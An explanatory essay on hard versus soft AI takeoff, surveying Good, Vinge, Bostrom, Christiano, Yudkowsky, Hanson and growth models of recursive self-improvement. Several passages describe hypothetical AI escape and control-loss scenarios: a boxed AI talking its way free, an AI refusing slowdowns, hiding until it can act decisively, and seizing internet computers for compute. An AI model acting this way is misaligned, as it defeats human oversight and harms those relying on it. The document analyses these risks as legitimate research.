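# Can the Singularity be made soft, or is a hard takeoff inevitable?

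## What do "hard takeoff", "soft takeoff" and "inevitable" mean?

The technological Singularity is the transition to greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change that many writers on artificial intelligence expect to follow it. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability. In a soft takeoff, this takes years or longer, and people have time to see what is happening and correct it. A hard takeoff is too short or too abrupt for people and institutions to respond while it lasts, and authors define it as taking anywhere from minutes to months. In a long-running dispute, some argue that the process tends to become abrupt because each stage is harder to control than the last, while others argue that people can still influence its speed while they do most of the development work themselves.

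Much of this dispute is about what words mean. "Hard" conflates several properties, "control" has two senses, and writers who call the Singularity inevitable do not always mean that a hard takeoff is inevitable.

### Good's argument and the self-improvement loop

The idea goes back to British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought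 it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The argument implies that machines would design ever better machines, but it doesn't establish how quickly. It holds equally well whether each generation takes an afternoon or thirty years to design the next. It also starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so it leaves out the years in which weaker machines help human researchers with part of the work.

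Researchers now call the mechanism recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do some or all of the research that produces better AI systems. People first build a system that can do some research tasks, such as writing code or running experiments. This speeds up research a little, so a better system arrives sooner. That system takes over more of the tasks, and the cycle repeats. The effect depends on the share of the work that AI does. While people do nearly all of it, a large improvement in the AI barely changes the pace of research.

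*Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), uses rough numbers to show how one improvement can speed up the next. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast as the last. This feedback loop is too small to notice. If Google's products did most of its employees' work, the same 10% improvement would speed up the whole company by nearly 10%. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it.

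Eric Drexler, an engineer who expects AI to arrive as a collection of specialised services, treats self-improvement as a matter of degree, as Barnett explains in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020). Drexler's scale runs from a system that the entire world works to improve to one that improves only itself and gets almost nothing from outside. A company full of engineers and AI assistants falls between the two, and the self-improvement loop can run there as well. The word "self" can therefore mislead, because it suggests one program rewriting its own code, as some early writers imagined.

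### Vinge's three outcomes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, built his account of the Singularity on Good's argument. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the change to be fast by analogy with evolution. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if's" in their heads instead of testing solutions in the world, one generation at a time. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would, he argued, leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the other animals. He thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye", and that its trigger would probably surprise even the researchers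 responsible.

The same essay gives the best-known wording of the inevitability claim: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." Vinge argued that competition makes it so, because every advance in automation gives such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He was less fatalistic about how the Singularity happens than about whether it does. He wrote that people initiate it and have some freedom to set the initial conditions, although, as with starting an avalanche, the right nudge may be hard to identify.

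The terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" appear in *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), a message that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to a mailing list in September 1998. Vinge set out three outcomes "for planning purposes": the Singularity does not happen or nobody can recognise it, it comes with a hard takeoff, or it comes with a soft one. He then ranked particular scenarios by likelihood, though he called the exercise "really foolish". He ranked a "very hard takeoff" from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning very large numbers of small networked processors, as the most likely. The second was no Singularity, because people never get beyond the software engineering methods of the time and fail to manage complexity. Two scenarios tied for third: technology amplifies human intelligence, or humanity and its networks grow into a single intelligence, "Metaman", probably with a very gentle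 takeoff.

Vinge gave no probabilities, so his ranking shows only that he thought a very hard takeoff was more likely than any other single scenario on his list. He expected the speed to depend on how superhuman intelligence was reached. He saw a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff from AI research, but thought amplified human intelligence might develop slowly and then be explosive once it arrived.

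Seven years later, Vinge (2005) said in a talk that the complete transition takes years in a soft takeoff, and that people may even disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff happens in a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors". He compared the onset of a hard takeoff to that of an avalanche or an earthquake, and said it was quite possibly beyond rational planning. He also noted that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and that nothing there has to become infinite. He found many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff and very few in a hard one, and he suggested amplifying human intelligence as a way to try for a soft one.

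### How long is a takeoff?

Later authors kept the contrast but changed the timescales. Bostrom measures the time a system takes to go from roughly human-level to "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. The reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, instead defines a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades, and a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months and escapes human control.

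Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth rather than by when AI becomes "human-level" or "superintelligent". He calls a takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently. So even a slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change on record, and a still faster one would follow. Barnett notes that the definition also allows for a case in which output never doubles within a year, which he calls "no takeoff".

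| Author | What is measured | Soft or slow | Hard or fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Length of the whole transition | Years | Perhaps under 100 hours, no obvious precursors |
| Bostrom | Clock time from human level to strong superintelligence | Decades or centuries (months or years are "moderate") | Minutes, hours or days |
| LessWrong | Time an AI takes to improve itself to superintelligence | Years or decades | Minutes, days or months |
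| Christiano | Growth of world output | A four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling | The one-year doubling comes without it |

These definitions classify the same events differently. A six-month takeoff is hard in the LessWrong entry, moderate for Bostrom, and between Vinge's two categories. A three-year takeoff is soft for Vinge and moderate for Bostrom, but it could still be fast by Christiano's test if the economy showed little sign of it until the end. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises this difficulty. If AI begins as a small part of the economy and grows faster than the rest, total output may hardly move until AI is close to transforming everything, so slow progress in the laboratory would look sudden in the economic statistics.

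Tom Davidson avoids part of the problem by defining takeoff speed in terms of tasks. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he measured the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within a year, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

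People who disagree about how fast a takeoff would be often also disagree about whether it would be local. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of a hard takeoff, described a single AI quickly reaching a level at which the rest of the world can no longer control it. Hanson, his opponent in a long debate, denied that one project would pull so far ahead of everybody else. People therefore associate Hanson with a "slow takeoff", although he has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months.

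### Short, abrupt, and too fast to correct

Calling a takeoff "hard" implies that it is short, that it is discontinuous, and that it leaves no time to respond. A takeoff can have one of these properties without the others, and the dispute about steering depends mostly on how much time there is to respond.

A discontinuity is a break with the past trend. The researcher Katja Grace measures it in years, so a single advance equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate is a ten-year discontinuity. A takeoff without such breaks is continuous, but it can still be fast. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that even a hard takeoff can be drawn as a steep continuous curve. The Astral Codex Ten post compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since points a millimetre apart are close in height, but still very steep.

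Smooth progress may even be faster than progress that comes in a sudden jump. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* explains why. When useful AI arrives gradually, developers can use it for AI research early, which starts the feedback loop sooner, whereas they get little help from AI before a single late jump.

Whether anyone can correct a takeoff depends on its speed relative to the response time, the delay between a change in the process and the moment a human correction takes effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some dangerous ability grows along a smooth exponential curve, and that a government needs twelve months from noticing a problem to having a rule in force. If the ability doubles every two years, it has grown by about 40% when the rule arrives, and the rule probably still fits. If it doubles every month, it has grown about 4,000-fold.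 Growth is smooth in both cases, but in the second the rule addresses a situation that ended long ago, and the government's next rule will be just as late.

A discontinuous takeoff can also leave time to respond. If ten years' worth of ordinary progress happened overnight and little improved for the next five years, people would have those five years to respond, unless the jump itself had done irreparable damage. Duration alone isn't enough to classify a takeoff either, because different people respond at different speeds. An engineer can stop a computing job within minutes, while a treaty takes years, so an eight-month takeoff might be soft for the company running it and hard for parliaments.

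Warning also matters, because people who see a fast process coming can do some of the work of responding beforehand. Vinge's phrase about precursors is therefore as important as his 100 hours. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the changes would come far faster than human institutions can handle, with no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error, so the useful work has to happen in advance.

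A takeoff can start soft and become hard. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a process that stays gradual until AI is somewhat below human level in general intelligence, then turns abrupt after some threshold. This could make the process harder to steer, because years of manageable progress would lead people to expect it to stay manageable shortly before that changed.

### Control of a system and control of the pace

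"Control" can mean two different things. One is control of a particular system, meaning that it does what its operators intend and that they can confine it or switch it off. Good's condition that the machine be docile is about this kind of control, as is Vinge's 1993 argument against confinement. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, guarded by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. At that ratio, three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the guards.

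The other is control of the pace, meaning whether anyone can decide how quickly better systems follow one another. A developer with a perfectly obedient system might still lack this control, because its competitors have obedient systems too and none of them dares to stop. Vinge's remark about laws that merely let someone else get there first concerns this kind of control. Governments might also slow progress greatly and still lose control of a system that was already dangerous when they began. Muehlhauser (2012) contrasts an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, which could destroy everything people value, with a controlled one of enormous benefit, but "controlled" does not by itself specify a speed.

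The prisoner example shows how the two affect each other. A rapid pace leaves less time to test each system before the next replaces it, and a system that thinks far faster than its overseers gives them less time to act. But evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other. For example, a better method for making AI systems obey does not change the competition between developers.

### Three claims about the takeoff

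These distinctions split the original question into three claims that people often treat as one. All three assume that a Singularity will happen, which Vinge was far from taking for granted in 1998.

The most optimistic of these is that the takeoff would be soft without anyone steering it, because something in the process limits its speed. Research may get harder as fast as the researchers get better, or running experiments and building factories may take just as long however clever the planner is. Evidence for this would be improvements that require more and more effort, by enough to cancel what AI contributes to the work, or delays in the process that do not shrink as AI gets better. Evidence against it would be progress that keeps accelerating while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed, since only the AI's own contribution could then explain the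 acceleration.

Someone can instead hold that the takeoff is hard by default but that people can steer it. This view needs evidence that the loop is strong enough to run away if left alone, and that some measure can slow it or give people more time to respond. The measure also has to keep working late in the process. For example, a two-year pause may allow very valuable preparation, but if the takeoff that follows still lasts three months, it is still hard.

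The last claim is that the takeoff will be hard whatever anyone does. "Inevitable" has to mean this if it is to settle whether the Singularity can be made soft. This is much stronger than Vinge's claim that the Singularity will happen if it can. It is also difficult to establish, because it covers every measure anyone might try, including untried ones. Failed attempts lend it some support, though they may have been feeble or late. A general reason for failure would be stronger evidence, for example that competition defeats every agreement to slow down, or that the final stages happen too fast for humans to respond, however the early stages went. A single measure that kept working as the systems advanced would refute the claim.

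Measurements of acceleration cannot decide between the last two claims, since both predict that the process speeds up when nobody intervenes. Choosing between them requires a record of interventions or an argument about what interventions could achieve. People in the debate also don't always hold just one of the claims. Christiano became the leading advocate of a gradual takeoff, but he still put the chance of a fast one at about a third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Someone with those odds can expect a soft takeoff and still want a way to slow a hard one.

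## Why would a Singularity tend to become hard?

People who expect a hard takeoff sometimes say that a Singularity "wants" to be hard. They mean that even if it starts gently, it tends to become abrupt unless something holds it back. The origin of the phrase is unclear. It isn't in the appendix on choosing between possible futures in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which is an obvious place to look. The four-stage argument for the idea is reconstructed from points that Yudkowsky and others made separately.

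### The argument in four stages

At first people do all the AI research themselves. Then AI assists them, later it does most of the work, and in the end it does all of it. Bostrom's "crossover" marks the start of the third stage. The argument runs as follows:

1. People have less time to respond at each stage, because the process speeds up and human institutions do not.
2. People do less of the work at each stage, so they have fewer ways to slow it by changing what they do.
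3. The systems are more capable at each stage, so they can better resist correction if anything leads them to resist.
4. A rival who refuses to wait gains more at each stage, so developers find it harder to agree to wait.
5. Each stage is therefore harder to control than the last, and a takeoff that nobody slows early tends to become one that nobody can slow.

While people do all the research, they can slow it by working less or stop it by not working at all. Once AI does most of the work, stopping their own work may only slow the research, and once AI does all of it, the research carries on as before. People then need another form of control, such as owning the computers or having the right to refuse permission. These controls can last long after people stop doing the research. A manager who must approve every new model does almost none of the work and can still stop all of it. However,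 approval takes up a larger share of the project's time as the work speeds up. If a review takes a week and each new model takes a year to build, the review slows the project by about 2%. If each model takes a week, the review halves the project's speed, and the developer has a strong reason to drop it.

In *Re: making microsingularities*, a mailing-list message from May 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) said he thought that deliberately slowing a Singularity would help very little if a hard takeoff was possible. He wrote that much of the risk from a hostile AI is that it would refuse to slow down while its makers tinkered with it. A slowdown would then work only on the systems that already cooperate, not on the ones that make it necessary. He thought that even a well-meaning AI might refuse, because a smart one could foresee that if every such system agreed to wait, somebody would sooner or later build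 one that did not.

More ability to resist matters only if a system has some reason to resist. In *how shall the singularity take off?*, another message from 2001, spike imagined the opposite case. Some humans would like to turn back the advance of knowledge, and an AI might come to share their wish and have far more power to act on it. The AI might then make the takeoff soft. Both writers were guessing about systems that nobody had built, so their messages show only that the premise depends on what the systems are like.

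The premise about rivals rests on a rule of thumb in *The Plan to Singularity* that, in a large group of people, you should assume at least one will do the thing you are worried about. A year earlier, in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) considered having all of humanity raise its intelligence in step, but expected cheaters to break the arrangement.

Yudkowsky's own plan shows how strongly fear of a rival can affect someone's choices. In 1999 he estimated that, at the current rate, nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020. He feared that weapons made with nanotechnology could kill everyone. So he proposed to build a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005, ten to fifteen years ahead of his own forecast, and said that people were in no position to be picky about what kind of Singularity they got. Nobody built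 the weapons, but his fear of them was enough to make a race look necessary.

### A fixed response time

To illustrate the shrinking time to respond with invented numbers, suppose a correction always takes six months. The capability of AI systems doubles every 12 months while people do the research, then every 6, 3 and 1.5 months in the three later stages. If *d* is the doubling time in months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(6/*d*) before a correction arrives.

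| Stage | Doubling time | Growth before a six-month correction takes effect | Response time that would keep this growth at 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research | 12 months | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| AI assists | 6 months | 2 times | 3 months |
| AI does most of it | 3 months | 4 times | 6 weeks |
| AI does all of it | 1.5 months | 16 times | About 3 weeks |

An institution that always takes six months to make a correction goes from being slightly late to being hopelessly late as a takeoff speeds up. If each stage lasts for two doublings, the stages take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, so the first takes up more than half of a takeoff of nearly four years. In that stage, people could make four corrections, one after another, and learn from each. In the last stage, a correction started on the first day takes effect three months after the stage is over.

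By the same arithmetic, a developer that pauses for six months while its rival carries on falls behind by a factor of 1.4 in the first stage and a factor of 16 in the last. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains why having a lead helps less than one might expect. ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everybody else.) Suppose that the leading project discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public research. It is then like a car that gets most of its acceleration from a wind that pushes all the cars equally. Its lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time, because the car behind covers the same distance much sooner. Keeping a three-year lead all the way through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years under ordinary conditions. A leader that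 planned to use its head start to be cautious would therefore have fewer months in which to do so. Secrecy weakens this effect, since a project that makes most of its own discoveries and shares none of them doesn't depend on research that its rivals can also use.

### The missing premise about speed

The falling doubling times in the example are assumptions, and the argument depends on them. If capability instead doubled every two years in all four stages, control would still get harder from stage to stage, because people would do less and less of the work and the systems would become better able to resist. But people might lose control only slowly, since a six-month correction would always arrive when capability had grown by only about 19%, and a rival who ignored a six-month pause would always gain the same 19%.

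A takeoff does not become fast just because AI becomes harder to control. The argument for a hard takeoff must also assume that each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one by more than the next one has become harder to find. If that is false, AI could take over all AI research and the pace of progress might barely change.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea of AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on unsupported growth assumptions, and that the defences by Bostrom and fellow philosopher David Chalmers do not overcome the case for scepticism. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue instead that there is empirical evidence for the premise, and that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.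 Their claim concerns research that AI has already taken over, so steady progress before then would not be strong evidence against it.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden rise

Yudkowsky had been trying to supply the missing premise since the 1990s. *Singularity Analysis*, which he called a series of educated guesses, describes an AI that rewrites its own code. As it gets more intelligent, it can make the code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent still on the same hardware. This continues as long as each gain leads to one at least as large, but the AI gets stuck if the gains shrink. Yudkowsky expected it to get stuck first below human level, because it would not yet understand its own architecture. Once it did, he expected "a sharp snap upwards" that would quickly carry it past human ability. He allowed that an AI might stay at about the human level if the quantities happened to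 balance, but for ten years at most.

He gave the fuller version ten years later, in blog posts from his debate with Hanson, which the two and their colleagues later collected in a book. The argument starts from the difference between receiving a return and reinvesting it. *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the example of a friend who buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 and spends the $500 it pays each year. After fifty years of rolling the bond over, the friend has received $25,000 and still owns $10,000. Someone who put every payment into more bonds at the same rate would own about $115,000. Yudkowsky (2008) applied this to AI research in *Hard takeoff*. Human brains have stayed about the same while they improved technology, so the results of research did not improve the researcher. An AI that improves its own thinking reinvests those results. He noted that computing hardware was improving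 exponentially with people doing the research, and said it would be odd if the curve kept the same shape once the improving computers did the research themselves.

Yudkowsky gave other reasons besides this feedback loop to expect sudden rises. One is the cascade, in which one improvement makes the next possible. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* uses human evolution as its example. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, but their abilities differ greatly. Yudkowsky guessed that understanding what other members of the group were thinking led to better self-understanding, which then supported further abilities. A developer watching such a cascade might see many small changes have modest effects, and then a few more have enormous ones. He said that this evidence only "lightly suggests" a threshold, and that it might not apply at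 all to AI built by programmers.

Another route to a hard takeoff is the sudden use of resources that already exist. Suppose an AI runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It then turns to the simpler job of finding security flaws in other people's computers, and takes over a large part of the internet. Or it finds profitable work and rents the machines legally. Yudkowsky suggested that 10,000 times as much computing power might make the AI only ten times as fast at improving itself, but that would still cut the fifty years to five. Every later improvement would also run on 10,000 times as much hardware. He compared the AI to a pile of uranium. Adding more uranium doesn't change how each atom behaves, but past a certain size the neutrons from each fission cause, on average, more than one other fission, and the reaction sustains itself.

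An overhang is computing power that lies unused until a new advance can exploit it. Sandberg described one in 2001 in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*. Programmers found it cheaper to run slow programs on more hardware than to write better programs, so the hardware could do more than it was being used for. Yudkowsky saw another overhang in raw speed. A 2008 processor performed about two billion sequential steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, a ratio of twenty million to one. If somebody found out how to make computers think well, high-grade thought might suddenly run at computer speed. A reader replied that the comparison is misleading because the brain does an enormous number of things in parallel. The overhang argument is also weaker when developers already use nearly all the computing power they can get, since less is left for a new advance to exploit.

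Yudkowsky expected one more jump from insight, when an AI understands AI theory as well as human researchers do. His test was whether it could rewrite both its own code and the field's standard textbook. He thought it could then improve the methods by which it improved itself. A commenter on *Hard takeoff* pointed out that this condition might make the takeoff softer. If nothing dramatic happens until an AI can rewrite a textbook, people may have years or decades of warning, and if programmers add one skill after another, progress may stay gradual for a long time.

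### The keyhole

The boldest claim in the 2008 case is that a gentle rise would be a coincidence. Yudkowsky argued that when a system's improvements feed back into the system, they should either peter out rapidly or run away, and he called the second outcome "FOOM". For a rise at the speed of human affairs, the difficulty of further improvement would have to grow at just the right rate to offset the system's growing ability, through every cascade and every sudden gain in hardware. He called this the "soft takeoff keyhole". He mocked the idea that an intelligent designer would make the easy improvements first and then slow down by the right amount in the right places, and asked why the slowdown should begin around the human level.

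Yudkowsky had refused to make numerical predictions because real progress would have too many jumps and bottlenecks to calculate. One reader thought this was inconsistent with ruling out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that predicting a path differs from estimating the size of a target. Astronomers may not know exactly where an asteroid will go, but they can still say that it must pass through a very small region of space to hit the Earth later. In his view, the range of speeds that people find comfortable was a similarly small target.

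This answer works only if nothing aims the process at the target, but human involvement does. The same reader observed that people will do all the work of improving AI at first, possibly for many years, and that AI will depend on the human economy for a while after that, for example to make its parts. Unlike an asteroid, which can come from anywhere, a takeoff starts inside the range of human speeds, so the open question is how soon it leaves that range. The staged argument gives a better reason than the keyhole argument for expecting it to leave, because it covers what changes along the way.

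*Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* records that Yudkowsky also applied the keyhole image to levels of ability. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky said early on that a close result would surprise him most, because a program would probably be either much worse or much better than any human. AlphaGo won four games to one. He joked that AI had been about as good as the best human players for one week in late January. Vinge had made much the same point in a remark that Muehlhauser used as an epigraph, saying that computers will probably be as smart as humans, "but only briefly". But the Go match shows only that the range of top human ability is narrow, and a program can cross a narrow range quickly without its progress speeding up. AlphaGo did not design its successors, and its programmers improved it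 at the pace of human engineering.

There is also a mathematical objection. Yudkowsky illustrated reinvestment with an equation in which capability grows in proportion to itself, d*y*/d*t* = *my*. A later commenter called his choice between growth that peters out and growth that runs away a false dichotomy, since *m* can take any value and no special value divides slow from fast. With *m* at 0.05 a year, capability doubles about every fourteen years. At 0.7 it doubles every year, and at 8.3 every month. All three are exponential growth, and none needs fine tuning. The objection holds for the equation but doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he doubted that growth would stay exponential once AI did the research. If *m* rises with capability, a system that starts at 0.05 will take less and less time to double its capability.

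Modelers disagree about what usually happens. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* mentions a view, attributed loosely to Christiano and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, that attempts to model the process mathematically typically produce a soft takeoff. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. The two findings are compatible if the first group assumed weaker returns, so the keyhole claim cannot be supported without an estimate of how large the returns are.

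### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) agrees with Sandberg that several people had written formulas for sudden speedups in economic or technological growth, but that hardly anyone had treated Good's intelligence explosion formally. He argues that the dispute depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which are how much more thinking comes back each time thinking is used to improve minds. An investment of computing power, faster computers or better algorithms produces thinking, which goes into making larger brains, faster brains or better designs for minds, and these do more thinking.

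How much an AI can improve itself depends heavily on how much each improvement helps it find the next. Suppose that one unit of improvement lets an AI find another half unit, which lets it find a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds two units. If each improvement is instead 0.9 times the one before, the total approaches ten units, and at 0.99 it approaches a hundred. At 1 or above, it grows without limit. A difference in returns too small to notice in a single round can therefore separate a modest gain from an explosion. Like Good's original argument, though, this calculation leaves open how long each round takes.

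Yudkowsky looked for evidence of the real returns in human evolution, the history of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. The evolutionary argument also appears in *Hard takeoff*. Human brains are about three times as large as those of a typical primate of the same body size, and natural selection, which cannot plan, produced them from smaller primate brains through a modest increase in size and some changes in design. This would have been impossible if each equal step in intelligence had required exponentially more brain. He contrasted a roughly fivefold growth in brain size over five million years with an AI that could spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

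Chess gives mixed evidence. People who spend steadily more time studying the game improve at a fairly steady rate, but a program that searches possible moves needs exponentially more computing power for the same steady improvement. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to people learning the regularities of chess while the program searches blindly. So the returns depend on how good the thinking is and can't be predicted from computing power alone.

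All this evidence comes from cases in which the loop was open, meaning that what was improved did not improve the process improving it. Evolution improved brains, engineers improved chips with brains that stayed the same, and programmers wrote the chess programs. Yudkowsky regarded this as a reason to expect faster progress when the loop closes, but it also means that none of his examples measures the closed loop. He discussed the disputes about how to read such evidence, and proposed that each side next write down its assumed returns as curves and say which curves history has ruled out. This is much more cautious than his 2008 summary, "AI go FOOM".

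Some critics of the earlier posts tried to calculate limits directly. *Why AI may not foom*, a reply to *Hard takeoff*, observes that a program running at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. Programmers get the largest gains by choosing the right general method and smaller ones by adjusting details afterwards. This limits how far an AI can speed up a fixed program. It limits much less what an AI can gain by finding a different method or learning to do something the old program could not do at all, and these gains matter most in Yudkowsky's account.

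### From a tendency to an inevitability

Even if the missing premise is true, "wants" describes a tendency, not an inevitability. A broom standing upright on someone's palm always tends to fall, but most people can learn to keep it up by moving their hand. Hardly anyone can balance a pencil, because it falls faster than a hand can react. In the staged argument, the takeoff is like a broom that gets shorter over time, so people have less and less time to correct it. That is a good reason to act early, but the argument doesn't show how little time people would end up with, and it assumes that their responses never get faster.

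The response time could fall. Suppose the six months in the earlier example consist of one month to notice a problem, two to understand it, two to decide what to do and one to do it. If AI tools cut noticing and understanding to a week in total, the whole response takes about three and a quarter months. In the last stage, capability then grows by a factor of about 4.5 before the correction takes effect, instead of 16. If people have also agreed beforehand what to do about a particular warning, the two months of deciding disappear, and capability grows by a factor of only 1.8. That is less than it grew in the second stage with the original six-month response.

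These savings apply only to problems that somebody foresaw and that people can detect. In the discussion of *Hard takeoff*, one participant argued that people could not react even to a six-month takeoff, because the AI would probably stay hidden until it could act decisively. Governments may also need more than six months to act. In his 2001 message, Yudkowsky expected policymakers to put the decision off forever, always promising to make it tomorrow.

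Machines have much more room to speed up than people do. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, notes that computation is still far from the physical limits on processing speed. Using AI to speed up the human response would help close the gap, but Forethought argues that people cannot always delegate the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems. Some decisions may be needed before those systems are good enough to help. A government that hands its deliberation to AI to keep up also gives up some of the control that a faster response was meant to protect.

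## What does the mathematics of self-improvement say about speed?

The missing premise about speed concerns whether research effort outpaces the difficulty of further progress, which Bostrom expressed as a ratio. *Superintelligence 6* gives the rate of change in a system's intelligence as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter.

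The ratio can produce almost any speed. If a fixed team works on a system that stays equally hard to improve, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If the system does the work itself, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance also halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If recalcitrance instead doubles whenever intelligence doubles, it cancels the extra effort, and intelligence again rises by the same amount each year.

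One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion thought Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff was weak. Its main grounds for expecting low recalcitrance were unused hardware and unused content, such as existing text that an AI could learn from. The participant argued that developers had probably used up both already and that each could give only a single boost, so the case had to depend on an enormous rise in optimisation power.

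### Growth as a power of capability

To calculate a speed, modellers have to specify how effort and difficulty change with capability. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the form that economists usually choose:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is capability, *k* is a constant, and *r* is the returns parameter. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, the doublings shorten by a constant factor, so infinitely many fit into a finite time and *A* goes to infinity. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

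| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold growth) | *A* reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | About 75 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | About 20 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | About 5.8 years | After about 7.7 years |
| 2 | Half | Just under 2 years | After 2 years |

For *r* above 1, *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives the time until capability becomes infinite as *A*₀^(1 − *r*) / (*k*(*r* − 1)), where *A*₀ is the starting capability. If *A*₀ is 1, *r* is 2 and *k* is 0.5 per year, this time is two years, as in the last row.

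A value of *r* above 1 is not enough to make a takeoff hard, because the exponent sets the shape of the curve but not its timescale. If the first doubling took 20 years instead of one, a loop with *r* at 1.2 would need about 154 years to reach infinity. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years, and the equations he fitted to this history also go to infinity at a finite date. For nearly all of that time, nobody alive could have noticed the acceleration.

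### Where *r* comes from

Recent models of AI research derive *r* from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central equation is

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplication. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers gives only about 1.5 times the output, because they repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, every doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can sustain by about 24%.

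With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially only because the population did too. AI changes the calculation because better software amounts to more researchers. Suppose AI can do research as well as a person, and let *A* measure how efficiently it uses computing power. Research labour is then *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the amount of compute. Replacing *L* with *CA* gives *A* an exponent of 1 + λ − β, which is *r*.

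Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency raises the output of the AI researchers by about 52%, but new ideas also become harder to find, which cuts the result by 24%. Growth ends up about 15% faster than before. If ideas run out more quickly, with β at 0.8, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling slows growth by about 13%. In the table, a thousandfold gain takes under six years in the first case and about twenty in the second. Eth and Davidson think the data on AI software favour faster-than-exponential growth.

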